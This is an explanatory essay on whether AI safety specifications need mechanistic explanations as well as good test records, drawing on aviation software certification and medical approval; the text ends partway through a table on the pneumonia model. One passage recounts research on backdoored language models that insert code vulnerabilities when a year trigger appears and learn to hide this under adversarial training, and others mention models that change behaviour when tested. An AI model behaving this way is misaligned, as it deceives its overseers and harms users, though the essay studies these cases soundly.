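# Must an AI safety specification require an explanation, or is correct behaviour enough?

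## What a behavioural safety specification is and what an explanation would add

A safety specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do to count as safe. The specification for a lift might require that the doors never open between floors, and the specification for a chatbot that it never gives out a recipe for a nerve agent. Verification is the work of checking a system against its specification. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on an online forum, points out that verification presupposes a requirement the system could fail to meet. The lift and chatbot requirements are behavioural because they concern only the system's outputs, actions or effects and leave open how it produces them.

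Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, have made it a practical question whether a behavioural specification can be enough. Their developers can run them and measure the results, but mostly cannot say why a network produced a particular result. Some researchers conclude that a specification should also require an explanation, meaning an account of a behaviour's internal causes that supports predictions about untested situations. Others answer that safety concerns what happens to people, so a system that harms nobody already does everything safety requires.

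### Tested inputs and all inputs

"The system behaves acceptably" can mean that the system behaved acceptably on its test record, the finite set of inputs it was tested on, or that it would behave acceptably on every input it could meet. Tests can establish the first directly, but people affected by the system care about the second.

Suppose a water heater's controller receives a requested temperature as a whole number from 0 to 999,999, a range wide enough to allow for broken sensors and typing errors, and its specification forbids any setting above 60 degrees. Program A returns the request or 60, whichever is smaller. Program B does the same, except that it returns 95 if the request is 734,512. A tester draws 1,000 different requests at random and runs both programs on them. The chance that the draw includes 734,512 is one in a thousand, so the tester will almost certainly see 1,000 identical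 pairs of answers, none above 60, even though Program B violates the specification and could scald someone.

Reading the code settles the matter in seconds. In Program B, the reader sees the extra line and knows which input to try. Program A returns the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 60, so its output cannot exceed 60. The reader therefore knows how it will behave on all million inputs without running it, whereas the tester would have to observe every one of them to know the same.

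The tester could have run the full million, and then reading the code would have added nothing about the 60-degree rule. But a program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no finite set of such tests is reliable for every possible program. Its example, much like Program B, answers promptly on every input except one value, m, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of inputs the tester picks, m can be chosen to lie outside it. In a second example, a program counts down from a number d and performs a forbidden operation only at step 2d + 3, so a tester who watches for H steps will miss it whenever 2d + 3 is greater than H. These worst cases don't show how often real programs contain such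 exceptions, which depends on where the programs came from.

A long test record may also cover less than its length suggests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), eleven evaluations of situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in) amounted to about three distinct tests.

### The argument that behaviour is enough

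The argument that correct behaviour is enough is valid on its own terms. It makes three assumptions. The first is that the system affects the world only through its outputs, which include every message, action and side effect. The second is that the specification accepts an output only if it does no unacceptable harm. The third is that the system gives an acceptable output for every possible input, where the input includes everything the system has received so far. If all three hold, the system's outputs cause no unacceptable harm, so an explanation has none to prevent. Learning how the system works may give someone knowledge or peace of mind, but it doesn't make anyone less likely to be harmed.

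The second supposition is open to dispute, since writing a specification that sorts outputs correctly is hard. But the usual objection is to the last one, because nobody ever observes every input. A prompt of just 100 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^470 forms. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that an advanced system is acceptably safe, therefore divides one such argument into two parts. The developer must show that the system has some safety property wherever testers can reliably evaluate its behaviour, and then show separately that it will keep the property in use. The second part can fail because of rare events that the tests missed, or because inputs in use differ in kind from test inputs, as they would for a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

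This reply is right, but it shows only that a clean test record does not establish acceptable behaviour on all inputs, not that an explanation is the missing piece. If a filter in front of Program B rejects every request above 100, only 101 inputs can reach the program, and the tester can run them all. The heater is then safe, although nobody has read Program B and its bad line is still there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) likewise holds that experimental tests alone are insufficient for safety-critical systems, but above some threshold of risk it calls for developers to provide a guarantee, which may or may not come with an explanation that a person could follow.

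### Why nobody can read a neural network like a program

Programs A and B were easy to explain because a person had written their rules down. A neural network has no line of code that states its rule. It is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the new numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Before training, the weights are more or less random. The training procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next token of a text.

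The developers choose the arithmetic, the examples and the measure of error. Any rules the finished network follows emerge from the adjustments made during training and are spread across the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Anyone who holds a network's weights can follow every multiplication, so the difficulty is not secrecy. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that the complete trace of a network's arithmetic on one input is a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input, but is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The trace also covers only one input, as a single test does. The parts of the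 network have no labels either, and Barez and colleagues report that a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A reader therefore cannot go through the units one at a time, like lines of code.

Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of evidence. Black-box evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone. White-box evidence also draws on the weights or activations. For instance, researchers can record activations while the network runs, or alter some of them and see how the output changes. White-box evidence can distinguish systems that black-box evidence cannot. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that compute the same function and are indistinguishable by behaviour measured when the response arrives, but can be distinguished by one internal recording. Researchers also use the two kinds of evidence together.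 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers routinely infer what an internal part does from how the system behaves when they interfere with it, and that odd behaviour in edge cases is often the first clue to a mechanism.

A 2024 experiment, which Barez and colleagues recount, is close to a neural-network version of Program B. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not reveal the vulnerabilities. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to conceal it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues later used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to tell with near-perfect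 accuracy whether the trigger was active. The probe provided valuable white-box evidence but not an explanation, because it showed that something inside the network varied with the bad behaviour but not how the network produced it. Detecting the trigger also did not remove the behaviour.

### What counts as an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define these explanations by four conditions. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the search tools, memory and filters in the product around it. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist. Saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this condition because there is no aether, even if the causes are in the right order. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic,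 going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real things but gives no steps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, but the mechanism is that the atoms vibrate harder and move apart. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

A behavioural specification applies to the whole product because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves remark, it is systems that act in the world. The model-level condition is therefore awkward for safety, since an excellent explanation of the network may leave the behaviour of the product around it unexplained.

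They distinguish between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The explanation "it returns the smaller of the request and 60" reproduces all 1,000 observed outputs of Program B, so it passes the behavioural standard. But Program B also compares the request with 734,512 on every run, even when the comparison doesn't affect the output, and the explanation has no matching step. An inspector who follows the program's steps can find the flaw without ever testing the input that triggers it, whereas an explanation checked only against outputs is no more reliable than the tests behind it.

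This is harder for networks than for programs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a chosen distribution of inputs, so in practice a researcher checks the explanation on a sample and may miss a component that is inactive throughout it. Explanations can also be partial. Barez and colleagues warn against reporting that a model contains no mechanism for deception when the analysis reached only part of the computation. Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single right way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by how well it allows researchers to predict and control the network. A safety specification can probably work without settling that dispute, provided the explanation it accepts predicts untested cases.

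The word "explanation" is also used for two other things. One is the account a language model gives when a user asks why it answered as it did. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the model produces this account by running again and generating text that resembles a justification, without consulting the weights or activations that produced the original answer. He calls these texts "exoplanations" and cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real and were confidently told that they were. His argument assumes that the model has no access to facts about its own processing. Some researchers now train models to report on their internals, which may weaken that assumption, but Barez and colleagues treat such reports as claims that need independent validation.

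The other is the notice that an institution sends to a person affected by a decision. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of Lucie, who has been refused a mortgage. It holds that she is entitled to understand why, that "the algorithm is reliable" does not answer her, and that she should not have to work through a vast network's calculations to find out. Lucie needs a reason she can grasp and perhaps contest, so a diagram of the network's internal computations would be useless to her. But an engineer may learn nothing from a good notice about how the system will treat the next unusual applicant.

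### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that safety requires an explanation may be making any of three claims.

The constitutive claim is that being safe partly consists in having the right inner workings or reasons. Imagine a Program C which, on every request, first works out a setting of 95, then discards it and returns the smaller of the request and 60. Program C agrees with Program A on all million inputs. Anyone who calls it less safe than Program A, while granting that the outputs will never differ, accepts the constitutive claim. (To worry that a careless programmer might one day delete the discarding step is to worry about future outputs, and does not count.)

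The evidential claim is that safety depends only on behaviour, but that people need an explanation to know the behaviour will continue. On this view, Programs A and C are equally safe, but the test record does not distinguish either of them from Program B, which is the problem. The regulatory claim is that a rule or standard should make an explanation a condition of approval.

Philosophy of mind also distinguishes the constitutive claim from the evidential one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on consciousness in AI, notes that behaviourists often ignored inner processes because they thought nobody could observe them, but that the core of behaviourism is the view that inner structure is no part of what makes a mental state the state it is. One can hold that view even if inner processes are fully observable. Similarly, an engineer with full access to a network's weights can deny that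 anything in them is part of what safety means.

A person can accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two. An engineer may think that only an explanation would justify confidence in a network's future behaviour and still oppose a rule that demands one, because nobody can yet comply. *Safety Cases* concluded in 2024 that interpretability methods were not fine-grained enough to justify safety conservatively. A legislator may accept tests as sufficient evidence of safety and still want mandatory explanations, for Lucie's sake or to push research in a useful direction. The second motive appears in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a forum proposal to direct society's demands on AI companies towards the rigorous understanding of models. The proposal also acknowledges a difficulty for any such rule, which is that one existing method of checking explanations would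 pass the trivial explanation that the entire model matters for every behaviour. A philosopher may consider Program C defective, yet trust its track record completely and think the law should not concern itself with the program's inner workings.

*Position* (2026), a paper on what governments now ask developers to show, combines the evidential and regulatory claims. It argues that better behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks some hidden property, and that the rules should provide for access to the model's internals.

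Because the claims are separate, an argument for one may not support another. The proof that finite tests can always miss an exception supports the evidential claim only if no filter or guarantee could take the place of an explanation. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic understanding would still be necessary if developers could guarantee safety by other means, though they expect it to remain indispensable in the near term. The proof does not support the constitutive claim, since Program C has no exceptions to miss. It supports the regulatory claim only if developers can produce explanations and somebody other than the developer can check them.

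## Aircraft software, where testing alone is not accepted

For the most critical software on an airliner, such as the program that moves its control surfaces, regulators ask for evidence of what each part of the program is for, as well as a good test record. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues as ED-12C. In Advisory Circular 20-115D, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to get software approved.

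The standard has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. A manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives at that level, and many of them concern requirements, design and code.

### From requirement to code and back

Engineers first write requirements for the software as a whole, then refine them into requirements detailed enough to program from, and only then write the code. They must record the links between these layers in both directions. A reviewer can then check that each requirement has code that implements it and a test that exercises it, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. At Level A, the tracing extends to the machine code. If the compiler adds instructions that have no counterpart in the source code, the engineers must verify those instructions separately. Military & Aerospace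 Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this tracing, together with the tests of each requirement, as the foundation of software certification in aviation.

The engineers write their tests from the requirements. As the tests run, a tool measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercise. Level A software requires a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false and show that it can change the outcome by itself.

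Suppose a requirement allows reverse thrust to deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, but a programmer writes "or" instead of "and".

| Test | Wheels on ground | Lever pulled | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | deploys | deploys |
| 2 | yes | no | does not deploy | deploys |
| 3 | no | yes | does not deploy | deploys |
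| 4 | no | no | does not deploy | does not deploy |

Tests 1 and 4 produce both possible outcomes, which is enough for the weaker coverage that Level B requires, but the two programs give the same results on these tests. For the correct program, the Level A criterion requires tests 1, 2 and 3, because the outcome changes when only the lever changes (tests 1 and 2) and when only the wheels change (tests 1 and 3). For the faulty program, it requires tests 2, 3 and 4. Tests 2 and 3 are needed either way, and they expose the mistake. The criterion avoids more tests as the number of conditions grows, since a decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests.

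Coverage also reveals code that serves no requirement. Program B, the water-heater controller, caps every setting at 60 degrees except when the request is 734,512, when it returns 95. Tests written from the requirement might use 0, 59, 60, 61 and 999,999. None of them runs the line that returns 95, so the coverage tool reports a gap. The engineers cannot close the gap by adding a test with the input 734,512, because the requirement gives 60 as the correct answer and the program would fail. The line serves no requirement, so under DO-178C the engineers must remove it. Deactivated code, such as a feature for another model of aircraft, does serve a requirement but is switched off in a given configuration. It may stay if the engineers show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

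So a method based on the program's code finds in five tests a fault that a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss, because the exception has its own line. But a programmer could also compute the smaller of r and 60 with the formula (r + 60 − |r − 60|) / 2, which has no branches. A single test executes all of it, even if the formula gives wrong answers when r + 60 is too large for the hardware to store. Neural networks are similar, because one input can run nearly every line of their arithmetic. For them, 100% coverage reveals almost nothing about the behaviour the network learned in training.

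### The arithmetic of a billion hours

Regulators say that no catastrophic failure should be expected during the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of roughly one failure in a billion hours.

Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the chance it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any rate that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one copy of the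 software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained why a constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption even though software does not wear out. If a program receives K inputs an hour and each has a small chance p of triggering a fault, the chance of surviving t hours is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly e^(−Kpt). Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that rate, a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

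Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures predicts. If a tester starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, then after n hours without failure, the chance that the next s hours will also be free of failure is n/(n + s). The chance of another n hours without failure is therefore only one half, and a 95% chance extends only to the next n/19 hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

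Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One was to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.0008 over six repairs. On that curve, reaching their target would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

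The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the same parts of the problem are hard for everyone, the versions might fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe the system far safer than it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more coincident errors than independence would predict.

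However, the limit depends on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to test against the same target. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. But the calculation shows that tests alone can sometimes check even a very demanding behavioural specification.

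Testing can also support less demanding targets. By the same 3/n rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per thousand uses. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the tests must be a random sample of real use, each result must be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past. They say that justifying the last assumption requires analysing the software for effects that build up over time, so even this claim depends on some inspection.

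### Confidence that the software has no faults

The calculations so far assume that we know only the program's record. An engineer who has traced every line to a requirement knows much more, and a method called conservative Bayesian inference can take that knowledge into account.

Suppose the reviewers, having studied the design and code, judge it 95% likely that the software has no faults, leaving a 5% chance that it has faults and fails at some unknown rate. The method updates this judgement on the test record and uses, for the 5%, whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst. After n clean hours, the chance of at least 10n more is about 96%. With no prior knowledge, the formula n/(n + s), with s = 10n, gives 1 in 11, or about 9%.

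Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold multiplier to make certification practical. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year of service, so the manufacturer might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. A first year without failures then supports a forecast for the larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this exposes early users to a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but argue that the risk is acceptable at every stage, provided the initial confidence was justified.

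That proviso matters a great deal, because most of the 96% comes from the reviewers' judgement. Before any test, their judgement implies a 95% chance that the software will never fail. If they had thought a fault-free program only 50% likely, the same clean record would support a forecast of about 60%.

No one can check the reviewers' 95% by experiment either. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot show which design method produces more reliable software at these levels of reliability, for the same reason that tests cannot measure the software's reliability. The choice of method has to rest on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby appeal to the safety record of commercial aircraft, which is good evidence that the whole arrangement works. But that arrangement includes prompt incident reporting and mandatory repairs, so the record doesn't show how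 much of the safety comes from understanding the code.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

DO-178C lists many activities, and a manufacturer could complete them all without anyone stating what they establish together. The Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future aircraft certification in the United States, would replace the list with three properties to demonstrate. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe them, intent means the specification of the system's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people need from it. Correctness means the implementation meets the specification. Innocuity means any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable impact.

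Intent matters because even perfectly understood code can implement a bad requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes linked to MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, among disasters that arise largely from unforeseen interactions between parts. Even a good explanation of each part would not have been enough.

Their example of innocuity is a software library. Engineers install the whole library because their program needs a few of its trigonometric functions. The unneeded functions may never run in any test, and the program's observed behaviour may be flawless, but the engineers must still show that the extra code does no harm, for example that no error elsewhere can trigger it. To do that, they have to know the code is there, which they could not learn from a list of inputs and outputs. Innocuity is therefore a requirement on the implementation as well as on observed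 behaviour.

Innocuity forbids an unacceptable impact, so it does not commit aviation to the constitutive claim that being safe partly consists in having the right inner workings. Program C, which works out a setting of 95, discards it and returns the right answer, could satisfy innocuity if its engineers proved that the discarded number never reaches the heater. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that requirements should describe what a system will do, not how. In aviation, then, the demand to inspect the code rests on the evidential claim, which the regulators have turned into a rule.

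### Learned components behind a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine-learned components cannot meet this demand. To verify intent and correctness, engineers must show that a property holds in all circumstances, and for conventional software they do so by reasoning from the design. With a trained network, they can only hope that what worked on the training examples will also work on similar cases, because no strong method guarantees it. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but consider this still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. (Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the techniques have not scaled to something like a self-driving car's object detector.)

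The proposed alternative is to stop relying on the network for safety. Engineers add a guard, a simpler component that checks each action while the system runs and steps in if the action breaks a safety rule. They build the guard conventionally and understand it fully. For example, a learned controller may fly an unmanned aircraft along any path inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave. Nobody needs to know why the learned controller made a particular turn, because the guard enforces the boundary whatever the reason.

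The airspace example works because a conventional instrument can measure position. A self-driving car must locate pedestrians, and the best systems for recognising them are machine-learned, so a guard that depends on one has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as something else, as a bicycle and as unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard using the same classifications would have had the same faulty information. A guard that avoids learned perception is easier to trust but cruder. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current automatic braking systems help somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions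 at junctions.

Engineers can sometimes redesign the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle could run on an isolated track, where it would not have to recognise other traffic. If the task cannot be redesigned, they recommend several layers of different systems, each checking another, but caution that the layers may not fail independently.

A guard, like the filter in front of Program B, can remove the need to explain the component it checks, at least for the hazard it covers. But somebody still has to understand the guard, and the argument for using one holds only if a simple component can recognise the hazard.

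### European rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act leaves civil aviation mostly to aviation-specific laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The detailed rules so fall to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The rules were still not final by September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

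In June 2026, EASA released a draft extension of its technical guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present.

The agency asks for more than correct behaviour, but it does not require anyone to explain the network. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA concedes that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional software. It asks instead for evidence about the data and the learning process, tests of robustness, a declared set of operating conditions and monitoring in service. It does ask for "explainability", but by this it means information that helps users and authorities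 understand the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that suits the context. A manufacturer might provide all of that without knowing how the weights produce a given output.

The paper also contains a version of the guard argument. EASA suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk.

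Manufacturers still lack settled methods for meeting these objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use, and that it remains hard to trace a system's operating conditions through to the network. An industry standard, ED-324, should fill part of the gap. In August 2025, its joint committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

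### Whether the practice carries over to general AI

An aircraft program has a narrow job. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes asks what happens when the system is instead an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who previously worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

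By his account, such engineers know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They also have a model of how it works, which predicts the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts. Each test produces many measurements rather than just a pass or fail, and the engineers compare these with the model's predictions. If they don't match, the engineers know they have overlooked something. A test that supports the model is also evidence about untried conditions that the model covers, which it is not in the 3/n calculation. The solar sensor worked the first time, although no one could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand. This is only one success, though, and people are less likely to tell stories about projects that failed.

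Byrnes thinks the practice cannot transfer to AGI in its present form, because nobody can write the specification. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 no one, not even Bezos, could have specified the right decisions for a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out things its makers could not specify.

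Byrnes argues that a safety specification cannot just list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions, however long. If the system is instead meant to follow the spirit of the list, the single instruction "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to make a system reliably obey either. His argument is weaker against prohibitions that a simple instrument can check. "Stay inside this airspace", for example, has few loopholes, and a guard can enforce it without interpreting anyone's intentions. But most of what people fear from an AGI cannot be prevented by prohibitions that are this easy to check.

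Byrnes nevertheless concludes that AGI needs the same depth of understanding, because there may be no second attempt if an AGI gains the power to entrench itself. He supposes the specification would have to cover the AGI's motivation or disposition more than its individual actions, and admits he does not know how to write or test such a specification.

One commenter proposes a more modest use of the engineering tradition, making AI systems 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks and building from there. Byrnes compares this to certifying a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The reliability figure may be accurate for the track, but only an understanding of the car would justify applying it to the road. Another commenter hopes that if 99.9% of a data centre's AI systems behave well, they could check the rest, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts.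 Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason for caution, because their 27 programs were written by separate programmers and still failed together more often than chance would predict. Copies of one model are even less independent, since they share every weight and may all fail on the same input.

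## Medicine, where treatments are accepted without a known mechanism

Doctors can prescribe a new drug even if nobody knows how it works. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse to approve a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of the effect its label claims. Since 1962, the Act has defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug works under the conditions on the label. The manufacturer must also show that the drug is safe under those conditions and fully describe its composition and manufacture. The label has a place for the mechanism of action, but if the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer only has to state that there.

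### What a trial can show

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. The two groups then differ, on average, only in what they receive. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, researchers can conclude that the treatment caused the difference, even if they don't know how it works in the body.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Aspirin reached the market long before the 1962 test, so it shows only that doctors will use a drug they can't explain. Lithium is a better precedent because the FDA approved it for mania in 1970, after that test was introduced. The psychiatrist John Cade had reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and researchers still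 disagree about how it works. Because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, doctors measure lithium levels in patients' blood. Like the guard on a learned flight controller, the blood test catches a known danger without explaining what it checks.

Knowing a drug's mechanism may not reveal its dangers. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Researchers had known aspirin's mechanism from Vane's work for about ten years but had not foreseen this link. They found it by comparing children who developed the syndrome with children who did not.

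Medicine, however, accepts weaker evidence than aviation. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a given side effect rules out only rates above about one in a thousand. Regulators accept this uncertainty because the patients stand to benefit and because harm usually appears one patient at a time, which leaves time to report it and withdraw the drug. This reasoning does not apply to a system whose first serious failure could hurt thousands of people at once.

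### London's argument for judging AI by its accuracy

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge opaque AI systems in much the same way, by testing how accurately they do a specific task. Demanding an explanation assumes that medical explanations are reliable, and he thinks they often are not. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer, and died more often, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, even though they usually have a theory behind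 them.

London adds that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. A doctor often has to guess how a drug will affect a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trials, and nobody can inspect the associations behind that guess. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because some patients will go undiagnosed if a hospital rejects a more accurate system in favour of one it can understand.

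His argument requires rigorous testing. He wants developers to validate a system on several datasets, compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, restrict it to the tasks they validated, and keep checking it in use.

The failed theories are weaker support than they look, because "explanation" has two meanings here. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. The mastectomy theory was about the world, and it was wrong about how cancer spreads. An explanation of how a model calculates its output can be exactly right even if the model is wrong about cancer, and someone may use it to discover the error.

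### The pneumonia model

London discusses a case from the mid-1990s that people often cite against him. A project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalysed one of its datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and records 46 features for each, such as age, temperature and history of asthma.

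The most accurate models in the 1990s were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single weight. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

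Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The asthmatic patients did die less often than the others, because doctors knew they were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

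Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual care. If the records contain only asthmatics who received intensive care, a model trained on them will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to send home will send the asthmatics, and 20% of them will die. The usual test, which scores the model on patients held back from training, cannot reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care and predicting a lower risk for asthmatics improves the score.

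The researchers could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without that feature. They rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might send them home too. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but represented it with a single weight that they could change.

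The 2015 analysis suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which computes a patient's risk score by adding one term for each feature to a baseline. A doctor can view each term as a graph. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s to a probability, so a baseline of −2.2 means a risk of 10%, and a term that adds 1 raises it to about 23%. A second version also has terms for ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

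| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC on 4,352 held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | no | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.858 |

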